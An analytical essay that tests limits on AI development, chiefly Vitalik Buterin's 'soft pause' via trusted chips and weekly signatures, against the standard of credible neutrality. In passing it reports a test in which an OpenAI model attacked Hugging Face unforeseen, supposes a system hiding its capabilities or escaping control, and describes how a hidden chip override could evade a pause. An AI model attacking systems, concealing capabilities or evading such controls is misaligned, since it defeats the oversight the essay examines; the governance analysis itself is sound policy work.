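# Credible neutrality as a test of legitimacy for rules that limit AI development

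## What credible neutrality means and which limits on AI it would judge

Credible neutrality is a standard for rules that decide high-stakes outcomes. A rule meets it when people can see, from the design alone, that the rule does not favour or disfavour anyone in particular. The idea developed around Ethereum, a public blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, with no owner). Vitalik Buterin (2020), the programmer who launched Ethereum, set it out in the essay *Credible Neutrality as a Guiding Principle*. Limits on the development of artificial intelligence (AI) are also high-stakes rules, because they determine which companies and countries may build the most capable systems, and on what terms. Those who lose out may well suspect that someone wrote the rules to disadvantage them, and Buterin's standard offers a way to examine that suspicion.

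Buterin's essay begins by asking why people resent some decisions and accept similar ones. When governments spend 5% of GDP on chosen projects or industries, the people who object often accept the far larger reallocations of capital that the same governments cause by enforcing property rights. Blockchain developers who give new coins to recipients they have picked anger people who accept the billions of dollars in new coins that Bitcoin and Ethereum were then paying to miners, the operators whose computers secured the network. Users object when a social media platform demotes posts for their politics, but few mind when a ride-sharing company drops drivers with poor ratings. Buterin considers some of this inconsistent, and thinks it a mistake to call a carbon tax statist intervention while treating property as natural law. But he also sees some merit in the intuition, because in the resented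 cases someone picked the winners or losers, while in the accepted ones the outcome followed from a general rule.

### Mechanisms, and what makes one neutral

Such a rule is what game theorists call a mechanism, which Buterin defines as "an algorithm plus incentives". It turns many people's inputs into a decision. In an auction, the inputs are bids, and the output is a winner and a price. In an election, votes determine who holds each seat. Private property is also a mechanism. Its inputs are people's gifts and sales, and its output is a record, sometimes only implied, of who may decide how each object is used. A mechanism that works well reaches the best outcome given what the participants want and gives them reason to take part honestly.

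Buterin explains credible neutrality with contrasting examples. The rule "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" is credibly neutral (a block is a batch of transactions added to the ledger, and ETH is Ethereum's currency), but granting Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code is not. Even if Bob deserves the coins, everyone else has to trust whoever judged his work, whereas anyone can verify who mined a block. In a pair of examples closer to public policy, Buterin counts a twenty-year monopoly for any invention as credibly neutral, although officials face hard cases in deciding what counts as an invention. A committee that distributes $1 billion among people trying to cure cancer is not credibly neutral, even though the cause is good.

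For neutrality to be credible, everyone must see that the mechanism is fair and know that everyone else sees it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Buterin also calls it a widely shared notion of legitimacy. It matters because blockchains and political systems exist so that large and varied groups can cooperate, and each member wants to know that the others will not abandon the system tomorrow. Members can't get that assurance if each only privately believes the mechanism is fair. Buterin holds that even a relatively uneducated observer should be able to recognise the neutrality despite hostile propaganda that paints the mechanism as biased. A rule falls short if only specialists can demonstrate its fairness, because its opponents can always find another specialist to dispute it.

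### The four rules

Buterin's first rule for building such a mechanism is not to write specific people or outcomes into it. The information in the result should come mostly from what participants do, with little from the rule's author. In a free market, for example, Charlie goes bankrupt because customers stop buying his widgets, not because someone decrees that his are useless and David's are useful.

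The mechanism should also be open, meaning that its rules are public and the public can verify that whoever runs it is following them. This matters because, as *Mechanism Design and Blockchains* (Mamageishvili and Schlegel, 2020) explains, many economic mechanisms depend on private information or a random draw, so participants must trust whoever runs them not to leak the information or rig the draw. Participants in an open mechanism can still keep some information private. Voters cast secret ballots, for example, and zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it.

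Simplicity matters because a simple rule is harder to design in favour of particular people. Given fifty parameters that interact in complicated ways, a designer can probably find settings that produce almost any result, including a favour for a friend. With one or two, the designer can still favour a broad class such as the rich, but can't easily favour a narrow group. Buterin and Weyl (2018) had made this argument earlier, in *Central Planning As Overfitting*, by counting "knobs", the settings a planner can turn. Property rights have few knobs even though they constrain nearly everyone, while regulations with ten thousand clauses have a great many. A carbon tax and a cap-and-trade scheme have the same number, since the planner fixes the price in one and the quantity in the other, and the market determines the rest. Rules with few knobs have fewer parts that can fail, leave less room for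 corruption, and can be understood by ordinary people. They also resist overfitting, a term from statistics for tuning a model so closely to past cases that it does badly on new ones.

Buterin and Weyl acknowledge that a single knob can still favour wealthy and well-connected people as a class. Counting knobs also depends on how one describes the rule, because one number can hide any amount of detail in its decimal places, and people often mistake familiar rules, such as the American electoral system, for simple ones. A system can also be trustworthy without being simple. Passengers trust aircraft they don't understand because planes land safely every day. Social rules seldom get such large, repeatable tests, so trust in them has to depend more on simplicity. By this reasoning, a worldwide limit on AI would be a hard case, since there is only one world to try it in and a failure might come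 only once.

Finally, a mechanism should seldom change. Buterin borrows the phrase "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for the position of people who choose rules without knowing what place they will have in society. Similarly, someone who writes a rule today cannot know who will gain from it in ten years, which makes it hard to favor particular people. Each amendment lets the people in charge adjust the rule using current knowledge of where their friends and enemies stand.

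### What neutrality cannot do alone

Buterin claims that some mechanisms are much more neutral than others, but he accepts that none is perfectly neutral. Mining rewards, for example, favour people with cheap electricity and good connections to hardware suppliers. Markets favour the wealthy over the poor and over those who rely heavily on public goods.

He also rejects what he calls "neutrality maximalism", the view that if people cannot do something neutrally, they should not do it at all. His example is a blockchain that pays every miner the same and every developer nothing. It treats the members of each group equally but underfunds the work of improving its code. Strict neutrality would limit people to solving problems for which neutral mechanisms are easy to design, leaving other needs unmet. He therefore also requires efficacy, meaning that a mechanism must solve the problem it exists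 for. A rule can be credibly neutral and still terrible, as critics often say of patents.

Where nobody has found a neutral mechanism, Buterin would temporarily accept an imperfect one with safeguards. One option is an expiry date, so that the mechanism lapses unless people explicitly renew it. Another is to cap how much it may do with a "Schelling fence", which Nathan Schneider, the editor of Buterin's *Proof of Stake* (the 2022 book that reprints the essay), explains as a constraint that participants commonly agree on. A third is to design the mechanism so that users can leave together if it goes wrong. This last safeguard is poorly suited to AI limits. People can abandon a blockchain, but a company cannot opt out of a national law, and a country that withdraws from a treaty may defeat its purpose.

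Buterin wrote in February 2026 that neutrality suits protocols and, within limited scope, certain institutions, while individuals should state their principles openly, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Ethereum Is Neutral, People Aren't*. The Ethereum Foundation (2026), the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, calls itself a "credibly neutral steward" in its March 2026 mandate. It refuses to certify projects or back particular companies, and it aims to reduce its own influence over time, but it chooses whom to work with by whether they share its principles. An agency that grants licences or sends inspectors would resemble the Foundation more than the protocol, although it could hardly promise to make itself unnecessary.

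### Compute and the three kinds of limit

Most proposed limits on AI development apply to compute, the computation used to train or run a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations used in training, not the number per second. A chip performing 10¹⁵ a second would need more than 300 years to complete 10²⁵ operations, but ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take under twelve days. Developers of the largest models therefore need big data centres.

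Limits on AI usually target compute because, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, it is detectable (data centres are large and draw a lot of power), excludable (an owner can withhold a physical chip, but nobody can recall a published algorithm), quantifiable, and produced by a very concentrated supply chain. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) restates the case and adds that excludability makes compute contested, since some countries already restrict exports of key hardware. Quantifiability helps neutrality because a rule can set a numerical limit without naming anyone, but excludability works against it because whoever can withhold chips can withhold them from rivals. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues warn in a summary of their paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, that compute controls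 could prop up the powerful and entrench authoritarian regimes. They also disclose that several co-authors work at OpenAI, a leading developer, and call the resulting suspicion of bias "healthy". Their disclosure illustrates the problem of credibility, since a sound argument can still come from people with a stake in it.

A threshold is a number, of compute or of measured capability, above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP. Crossing a threshold need not mean a ban. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating the number as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it. Updating matters because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, doubts the approach itself, arguing that the abilities of AI systems increasingly come from the software around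 a model and from the computing power used to run it. Even a rule with few adjustable parameters can become a poor fit. SB-1047, a Californian bill of 2024, relied largely on a cost threshold of $100 million to train a model, and Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, judged it "overfitted" after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

A licence is permission that a developer or seller must obtain before training, releasing or exporting something. Licences vary in how much they leave to an official's judgement. At one end is a permit market similar to cap-and-trade, which the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) discusses. Somebody must still define which training runs need a permit and stop developers from splitting a large run into small ones, and in carbon markets governments handed out too many permits. At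 the other end, officials assess how dangerous each company's work is and let it proceed accordingly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes such a scheme as ideal if well implemented, because companies would gain by choosing safer methods, but less robust to a malicious or incompetent government, because judgements of risk are subjective. In Buterin's terms, a permit with fixed criteria is close to the patent, and one based on assessed risk is close to the cancer committee.

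Inspection means that an outside party checks, on site or remotely, whether a developer is keeping a rule. Some remote checks need little access. Heim and colleagues point out that the operator of a data centre can already see how many chips a customer uses, what type they are, when they are used, and how much internet traffic they generate. A cluster that serves users exchanges data with the internet constantly, while one that trains a model usually reads data stored on the premises, so traffic alone hints at which of the two a cluster is doing. How easily a limit can be checked should also affect how lawmakers draft it. The essay Keep the Future Human argues that an international agreement needs hard limits, as unambiguous as possible, so that the parties can verify and enforce it.

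### Five questions for any limit on AI

Buterin wrote his four rules for blockchains, voting systems and social media. He has since proposed a limit on AI, a "soft pause" on industrial-scale AI computing, but no published work appears to score AI limits against the rules one by one. This report adapts his rules and the requirement of efficacy into the five questions below, which serve as a test for such limits.

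Credible neutrality is an imperfect fit for limits on AI. Bidders determine most of the result of an auction, but the people who write an AI limit determine most of its result in advance, when they choose the number or the criteria. A limit also exists to prevent an outcome, which looks like a breach of the rule against writing outcomes into the mechanism. The questions are therefore based on the assumption that a limit may specify a danger to prevent but may not specify who should win.

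1. Does the limit single out particular companies, countries or results? It can do so without naming anyone, if its authors picked a number that happens to spare one firm.
2. Can anyone read the rule and confirm that companies and officials are following it, including people who distrust both?
3. How many numbers and judgements does it contain that someone could adjust to help a friend or hurt a rival?
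4. How often does it change, and how much do the people who change it know about who will gain?
5. Does it reduce the danger that it exists to reduce?

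## The case that neutral limits on computing are possible

Some people who want technology to stay decentralised accept limits on AI, provided that nobody can aim them at a rival. Buterin is the best known of them and has supplied most of the argument. He worries that AI systems no one controls might destroy humanity or leave it permanently powerless, and that a government or company that does control them might come to dominate everyone else. An agency with broad discretion over who may build AI could reduce the first danger but add to the second, because anyone who captured the agency could use it against competitors. Buterin therefore looks for a limit that stops everyone's machines at the same time, with no way for its operators to make exceptions.

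Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, offers a moral argument that supports this, though he has only "medium confidence" in the essay overall. He suggests that in the average conflict both sides may have equally good cause to think themselves right, so a person who wins by any available means may be harming something of equal worth. He draws on the essayist Scott Alexander, to whom he is replying, who calls violence a symmetric weapon because it works equally well for good and bad people, and logical argument an asymmetric one because it works better for people who are right. An embargo on chips would be symmetric (this extends Buterin's argument), since it helps whoever controls the supply. A limit on everyone may not be asymmetric either, but each side could accept it even if its opponents had proposed it.

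### From techno-optimism to a pause button

Buterin came to accept limits in stages. In November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for technology and markets, Buterin (2023) replied in *My techno-optimism* that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He disliked delay and thought even a decade of it would do enormous harm, pointing to a century of gains in life expectancy that dwarf the losses from two world wars. But he had also run online polls asking whether people would rather have one party monopolise a technology too dangerous to leave open to everyone, or have everyone wait ten years for it. On three platforms, and for each of three possible monopolists, voters overwhelmingly chose to wait, which surprised him. The voters were presumably his followers, so the polls are weak evidence about the wider public.

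The 2023 essay also introduced d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software and vaccines with openly published designs, without giving more power to a central authority. Part of his reason is political, since where attack is easy, somebody can pose as everyone's protector and stay in charge permanently.

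Buterin acknowledged that his earlier essay contained no specific plan for slowing anything down. In *d/acc*, published in January 2025, he said the criticism he found most compelling came from people working on AI safety. They argued that if artificial general intelligence is three years away and superintelligence another three, the world doesn't have time to build all the defences he wanted, so somebody must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin still doubted that slowing down could work for long, because whoever cheats most gets ahead, but he allowed that it can work for a while, as nuclear non-proliferation has so far. He proposed a soft pause, a means of sharply cutting the world's AI computing for a year or two.

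In December 2025, the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres. Vitalik Buterin replied that policymakers and engineers should instead prepare a button that could cut computing power by 90 to 99% if the risks became more acute, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor described it as a plan for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. Buterin responded on X that the plan's supporters and detractors seemed committed to incompatible views of how fast AI will progress. He did not know which view would win out, according to *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026), an article from RT en Español, the Russian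 state broadcaster's Spanish service. He was open to a slowdown or a pause if circumstances justified it, but wary of proposals that might concentrate control in a few governments or large companies. He suggested that people agree in advance on indicators of serious risk from AI, such as severe economic crises or large-scale security threats. Francis's *Crypto Bubble Check* (2026) reported that by 9 November he was backing a slower race to build data centres.

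Indicators agreed in advance fit Buterin's rule against frequent change, since nobody yet knows whom a given trigger will favour. They might also bring the two camps together, because someone who expects no crisis gives up little by promising to act if one comes. His two examples would need a lot of work, though. Before an economic crisis could trigger a pause, somebody would have to decide that it was severe enough and that AI had caused it, and the companies with most to lose would contest both findings. Economic statistics also arrive late. And a system close to escaping control might give no warning, so the indicator would be triggered only after the moment for a pause had passed.

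### Why liability comes first

The soft pause is Buterin's second choice. He would begin with liability, letting people sue when AI causes them legally recognised harm. Liability is general, so lawmakers needn't guess which technology will be dangerous, and he thinks it is less likely than most regulation to become a poor fit.

He discusses four groups who might pay. He thinks making users liable gives the best incentives, because users decide what an AI system does. It would also push companies towards tools that follow a person's intentions and away from systems that act on their own. But many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that offer AI as a service and to those that develop it. More unusually, he suggests charging the owners or operators of any equipment that an AI hijacks while causing a disaster, which would give everyone who runs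 a server or a laboratory a reason to secure it.

Liability can't reach armies and other bodies that are in practice above the law. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster, and he expects any government that passes a safety rule to exempt its own forces and the companies that work closely with them. A lawsuit also comes after the damage, which is too late if the damage is irreversible. He says he would turn to the soft pause only if convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability.

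### How the soft pause would work

The scheme covers industrial-scale AI hardware, in practice data-centre chips, and exempts consumer devices. Each new industrial machine would contain an additional "trusted" chip that allows it to keep running only if it goes online once a week and fetches three digital signatures, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military affiliation.

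A digital signature is a string of data that a body computes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. Each week the three bodies would sign a short message, perhaps just the date. The trusted chip would let the machine run for another week only if all three signatures were valid. If any one body refused to sign, the machine would stop at the end of the current week.

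The pause is hard to use against one party because the signatures are device-independent. The signed message contains no serial number, owner or country, so a signature that works on one machine works on all of them. The signers can't stop a rival's data centre while keeping an ally's running. Buterin contrasts this with a law ordering data centres to shut down, because legislators can always add exemptions, and he expects that armies would get one.

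He adds an optional safeguard, in which the chip also requires a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain. This may matter more to neutrality than "optional" suggests. Without it, the three bodies could announce a halt and then privately send that week's signatures to one favoured army. The signatures would work on any machine in the world, but only the army would have them. If the chip requires proof of publication, nobody can use the signatures until they are public, so the bodies could not let the army restart its machines without letting everyone else do the same.

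Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years. He thinks a cut of that size could decide whether humans win a fast-moving contest with a runaway system, and that a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The remaining 1 to 10% seems to be hardware that the scheme deliberately spares, since every machine with the trusted chip stops when a signature is missing.

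If that reading is right, the size of the cut depends on how much of the world's hardware contains the chip. Suppose that factories fit it to every new industrial machine, that the stock of computing power doubles each year, and that older machines keep running. Leaving consumer devices aside, half of the stock would have the chip after one year and 94% after four. A halt would not reach Buterin's lower figure until the fourth year, or 99% until the seventh. Faster growth would shorten the wait. Even so, a government that wants to be able to order a halt in a later emergency has to start installing the chips years before it knows whether the emergency will come.

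### Mistaken halts and missed ones

Buterin argues that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until a critical moment arrives. That depends on how reliably the three bodies sign. Suppose each mistakenly fails to sign in 1% of weeks, because of a false alarm, a lost key or an internal dispute, and that these failures are independent. All three would then sign in a given week with probability 0.99³, or about 97%, and in all 52 weeks of a year with probability 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21%. The world's data centres would therefore have about a 79% chance of stopping by mistake at least once in the year. The trusted chip doesn't distinguish between training a new model and serving existing customers, so ordinary AI services would go down too.

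Requiring only two of the three signatures makes a wrongful refusal much less likely, because at least two bodies would have to err in the same week. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03% per week and 1.5% per year. The unanimous rule would match this only if each body wrongly refused no more than about once in 10,000 weeks, or roughly once in 190 years.

The two-of-three rule is less likely than the unanimous rule to stop the machines when a halt is warranted. If each body independently recognises the danger and refuses to sign with probability q, the unanimous rule stops the machines with probability 1 − (1 − q)³, because a single refusal is enough. The two-of-three rule requires two refusals, so it stops them with probability 3q² − 2q³.

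| | All three must sign | Two of three must sign |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken halt in a given week | 3.0% | 0.03% |
| At least one mistaken halt in a year | 79% | 1.5% |
| Warranted halt happens if q is 90% | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| Warranted halt happens if q is 50% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Warranted halt happens if q is 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| Bodies one must control to force a halt | 1 | 2 |
| Bodies one must control to prevent a halt | 3 | 2 |

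The two rules hardly differ when the danger is obvious, and differ most when the evidence is ambiguous and only one body is alert or brave enough to act. That could easily happen with a system that is good at hiding what it can do. The two-of-three rule also undoes one of Buterin's safeguards. He requires one signer to have no military ties, but two signers with such ties could keep the machines running over its objection.

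These figures depend heavily on the three bodies making their mistakes independently. If the bodies rely on the same intelligence reports, or a single cyberattack disables all three, their mistakes will coincide. In the extreme case where they always err together, both rules produce a mistaken halt in about 41% of years, so the second rule has no advantage.

A less drastic fix, which Buterin doesn't discuss, is for the bodies to sign every week but make each set of signatures valid for two weeks, so that machines stop only after two failures in a row. With the same 1% error rate, and errors independent from week to week, the yearly chance of a mistaken halt under the unanimous rule falls from 79% to about 4%. One body could still stop everything by refusing two weeks in a row. However, machines would run for an extra week in a real emergency, and the change wouldn't prevent halts caused by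 errors that persist, such as a destroyed key.

### Five questions for the soft pause

The scoring here is original, and it takes the five questions in order.

The scheme doesn't single out any owner of hardware, which is its great strength. Buterin contrasts it with export controls, which he says rest on trusting "our side" and distrusting the other. He also contrasts it with the proposal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to limit its machines. If the world must limit people, Buterin would rather limit everyone "on an equal footing". But the scheme has to name three signers, and he doesn't explain who would choose them. If Washington had influence over all three, few people in Beijing would call the arrangement neutral. Each of the main rivals could instead choose one signer, and the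 remaining countries could choose the third. Each side could then stop the machines but couldn't keep them running alone. However, each side could also threaten a worldwide halt to win concessions on other issues, such as trade.

A limit that treats countries equally won't cause them equal losses. In a pause, the leading country gives up a great deal, while a country with few data centres gives up little and may welcome the chance to catch up. Every numerical limit also faces the separate problem of whether a proportional cut or an absolute cap is fairer to both countries.

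People who distrust the operators could check half of the system, because anyone could see whether the week's signatures were on the blockchain. The trusted chip is much harder to inspect, and its maker might hold more power than any signer. A hidden override would let a favoured customer keep computing during a pause while everyone else's machines sat idle, and the public record would show no sign of it. Buterin suggests random inspections, but inspectors would need a way to tell whether a chip had such an override, and it is unsettled whether they could.

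The scheme has few settings that someone could adjust. Its designers must fix the number of signers, the interval between signatures, the depth and length of the pause, and the line between industrial and consumer hardware. Buterin gives no figure for that line. Because the factory installs the trusted chip, the line probably has to depend on the type of machine, in which case a company could avoid the limit by buying thousands of powerful consumer machines and linking them together. A manufacturer with friends in government could also lobby for a definition that narrowly excludes its own product. Buterin expects people to oppose any attempt to extend the scheme to their laptops, because going online every week for a signature is annoying.

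The larger gap is in the trigger, which the 2025 essay describes as warning signs that a nearly superintelligent system has begun to do things that risk catastrophe. Each signer would have to judge for itself whether those signs had appeared. The indicators he proposed in July 2026 could fill the gap if negotiators made them precise. Until then, officials would decide at their own discretion when to use the neutral switch.

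**How often would it change?** Public keys built into hardware are hard to replace, which protects the scheme from meddling. But an institution may dissolve or have its key stolen, and the procedure for installing a new one would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted control. The definition of industrial hardware would also go out of date quickly. Buterin estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, so he calls both liability and the soft pause stopgaps. Each time regulators updated the definition they would invite lobbying, but without updates, the hardware outside it would become more and more capable.

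The proposal might reduce the danger if enough countries took part. One critic quoted by Coinlive called it naive without military enforcement, which the critic thought would never happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but replied that almost all proposals for dealing with strong AI are somewhat difficult. That is fair, but it doesn't explain what would happen to a country that made its own chips without the trusted component. If an army, the kind of actor Buterin fears most, ran such chips in secret, it would be the only one still computing at full speed during a pause.

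The benefit also depends on what people do with the time. Buterin wants them to build defences against the methods a hostile AI might use, such as hacking, engineered plagues and mass persuasion. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that d/acc works only if its followers build nothing but technology that meets its criteria and pass that discipline on to people born long after them. This objection is stronger against d/acc as a permanent culture than against a two-year emergency programme. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 81* reports that the economics writer Nicholas Decker, criticising the AI Futures Project's plan, doubts that researchers can make a technology safe by theorising before it exists. Under a soft pause, researchers could still study existing models, though on a tenth or less of the hardware.

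Restarting may be the most dangerous step. Aventine reports an argument by Tom Davidson against the AI Futures Project's plan, which would hold back software while computing power kept growing. He argues that if such a deal collapsed, the sprint to superintelligence would be much faster than if nobody had paused. The soft pause has a similar problem because it idles chips without removing them. If factories kept doubling the stock every year, a two-year pause would end with four times the original computing power. Since only 1 to 10% of the original amount would have been running during the pause, restarting would multiply active computing power by 40 to 400. The jump would be smaller if companies bought fewer chips, which they might do if they couldn't run them.

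The signature rule also doesn't limit a pause to two years. Under unanimity, one body could prolong it indefinitely. An expiry date, which Buterin recommended in 2020 as a safeguard for imperfect mechanisms, would prevent this, but the machines would then restart whether or not anyone was ready. A gradual return would be safer, and it could keep the all-or-nothing property if the bodies issued signatures that were valid for only part of each week. Signatures valid for 17 hours a week would let every machine run about a tenth of the time, and the signers could lengthen that period step by step for everyone at once.

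### A model that no one holds whole

The soft pause limits machines, while the "transparent sandbox" Buterin suggested in November 2026 would limit control of a model itself. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), the model's weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour) would be physically split across several jurisdictions, making it hard for one organisation to control the full set. Buterin suggested this while arguing against Plan C, in which safety-minded companies would race ahead of the rest and then pause among themselves.

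One way to do this would be to store successive layers of the model in different countries. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the first site would do its share of the calculation and pass the result to the next. Any site could then stop the model by disconnecting, much as any signer can stop the machines in a soft pause. The arrangement would be slow. If data crossed between sites three times per token and each crossing took 50 milliseconds, one user would get at most about seven tokens a second. Training a model across borders would be harder still, because the sites would have to exchange far more data. But if a single company trained the model before splitting it, everyone else would have to trust that company not to have kept a copy.

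The sandbox is also much narrower than the soft pause, because it binds only developers who agree to join. Buterin doesn't rely on it alone. His alternative to a race between closed laboratories combines public access to models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). Public access and the sandbox both prevent a monopoly, but public access makes models harder to shut down. The holders of a divided model can switch it off together or separately. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a copy small enough for consumer hardware would also keep running during a soft pause.

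## The case that no limit on computing can be neutral

Many opponents of AI limits object that any restriction on computing power, however general its wording, will help some developers and hurt others. This objection has a stronger version than the one its best-known advocates have made. Buterin's rules work best for large groups, where a rule's author can't tell who will gain from it. But only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, and people in the industry know roughly how much hardware each one has. A legislator who writes "any developer above this number" knows whom the phrase covers almost as well as if the law named them. Even a soft pause, which treats every machine alike, puts the largest burden on whoever owns the most machines.

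### Who opposes limits, and what they sell

Guillaume Verdon debated Buterin in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* in April 2026, on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress and who benefits when power over it is concentrated. Verdon helped start effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Fear of centralised power drives much of the hostility to AI regulation in such circles, according to the forum post *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*. Verdon also has a commercial interest, because he runs Extropic, which designs AI chips. The debate's host, Eddy Lazzarin, works at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and has recorded his own episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause".

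Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has more at stake than either of them, since a worldwide cut in AI computing would reduce demand for its chips. He says that market forces already make companies pace themselves and that "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations" (Huamani 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sells neither chips nor models. Its article *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026) argues that there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño, 2026), also from Cato, examines the incidents Bernie Sanders cited in calling for a pause. Londoño blames human error for the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, where staff mistakenly gave models internet access during tests. He takes more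 seriously a test in which an OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face in a way its testers had not foreseen. But he thinks a well-staffed criminal group with a slightly weaker model could have done the same, so a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders.

Huang and Cato mostly argue that limits are unnecessary or harmful, not that they are biased. Londoño's point about attackers does bear on neutrality, because a limit that only law-abiding developers obey favours those who ignore it. The direct charge of favouritism comes largely from critics of monopoly, who probably disagree with Cato on most other issues.

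### Compliance costs

A small developer and a large one may need the same number of lawyers to understand a rule, but the large one can spread the expense over far more revenue. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) makes this argument about the differing privacy laws of US states, and cites a study that found fewer new apps in Europe under its privacy rules.

A reporting rule for AI developers could have the same effect. Suppose compliance took each developer 1,000 hours of work at $150 an hour, or $150,000. A start-up that spends $2 million a year would use 7.5% of its budget to comply, while a company that spends $1 billion would use 0.015%.

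However, a start-up of that size would never have to file the report if the rule applied only to training runs above a high threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. On chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, such a run costs about $140 million, and the paperwork would add roughly 0.1%. Europe's privacy rules hurt small firms because they applied to them, but a high threshold would exempt them. Even some opponents of a pause accept such a threshold in principle. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* compares a pause to India's "License Raj", under which big businesses hired lawyers and befriended officials while small producers stayed small, but it allows for guardrails on the largest frontier models.

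The exemption weakens over time if nobody updates the threshold. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost about $9 million after eight years, and the paperwork would cost about 1.7% of that. Raising the threshold would solve this but would break Buterin's rule against frequent change.

The total burden is also unknown. City Journal reports that the economist Will Rinehart puts the cost of complying with existing AI regulation between $4 billion and $177 billion. That range is wide and covers AI regulation in general, so it can't show that a limit on computing would be expensive. The compliance argument is good against a low threshold or a rule that covers everyone, but weak against a high threshold that someone keeps up to date.

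### Keeping the leaders in front

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan to slow AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, doubts that the largest AI companies can ever make a profit, and sees a moratorium as a way for firms that can't lock in their customers to get rid of the competition instead.

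Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, might bar leading laboratories from agreeing to pause. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. If the government imposed a pause, it would avoid the legal problem, though the leading laboratories could still lobby over the terms.

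Whether a pause helps the leaders depends on what it stops. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers earn back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors overtake it, so each week of delay is expensive. If that period lasts six months, a two-month wait for official approval, imposed on one company while its rivals carry on, would take away a third of it. But a one-year ban on training new models would help the same company if it could keep selling its existing model, because the six months might become eighteen. A soft pause would shut down most of the machines that serve customers, so the companies with the most customers would lose the most revenue.

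Having no limit isn't neutral either. According to *To unleash AI innovation stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already dominate the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. The three also make their own applications, so they compete with start-ups that depend on them. A pause would protect their lead, but an unregulated race might help them more by widening it.

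Leaders may also have an innocent reason to ask for limits. In a model by the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, summarised by UChicago Harris (2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Being first is worth a great deal, but a catastrophe harms every firm, whoever causes it. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. Firms may keep racing even when they expect the result to be bad on balance, because staying out wouldn't protect them. They would all be better off with a common constraint, and so may sincerely want one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support international work on tools for pacing AI. The petition is consistent with this explanation, though Fortune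 (2026) notes that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet.

The economists' model is theoretical and uses no data on how laboratories behave, but it also gives the critics some support. In the model, restricting resources doesn't always make the race safer, and when there are few firms, giving them more can make it safer. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. If she is right, the safest policy would involve choosing who may compete, which a neutral rule must not do.

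### Firms that help write their own rules

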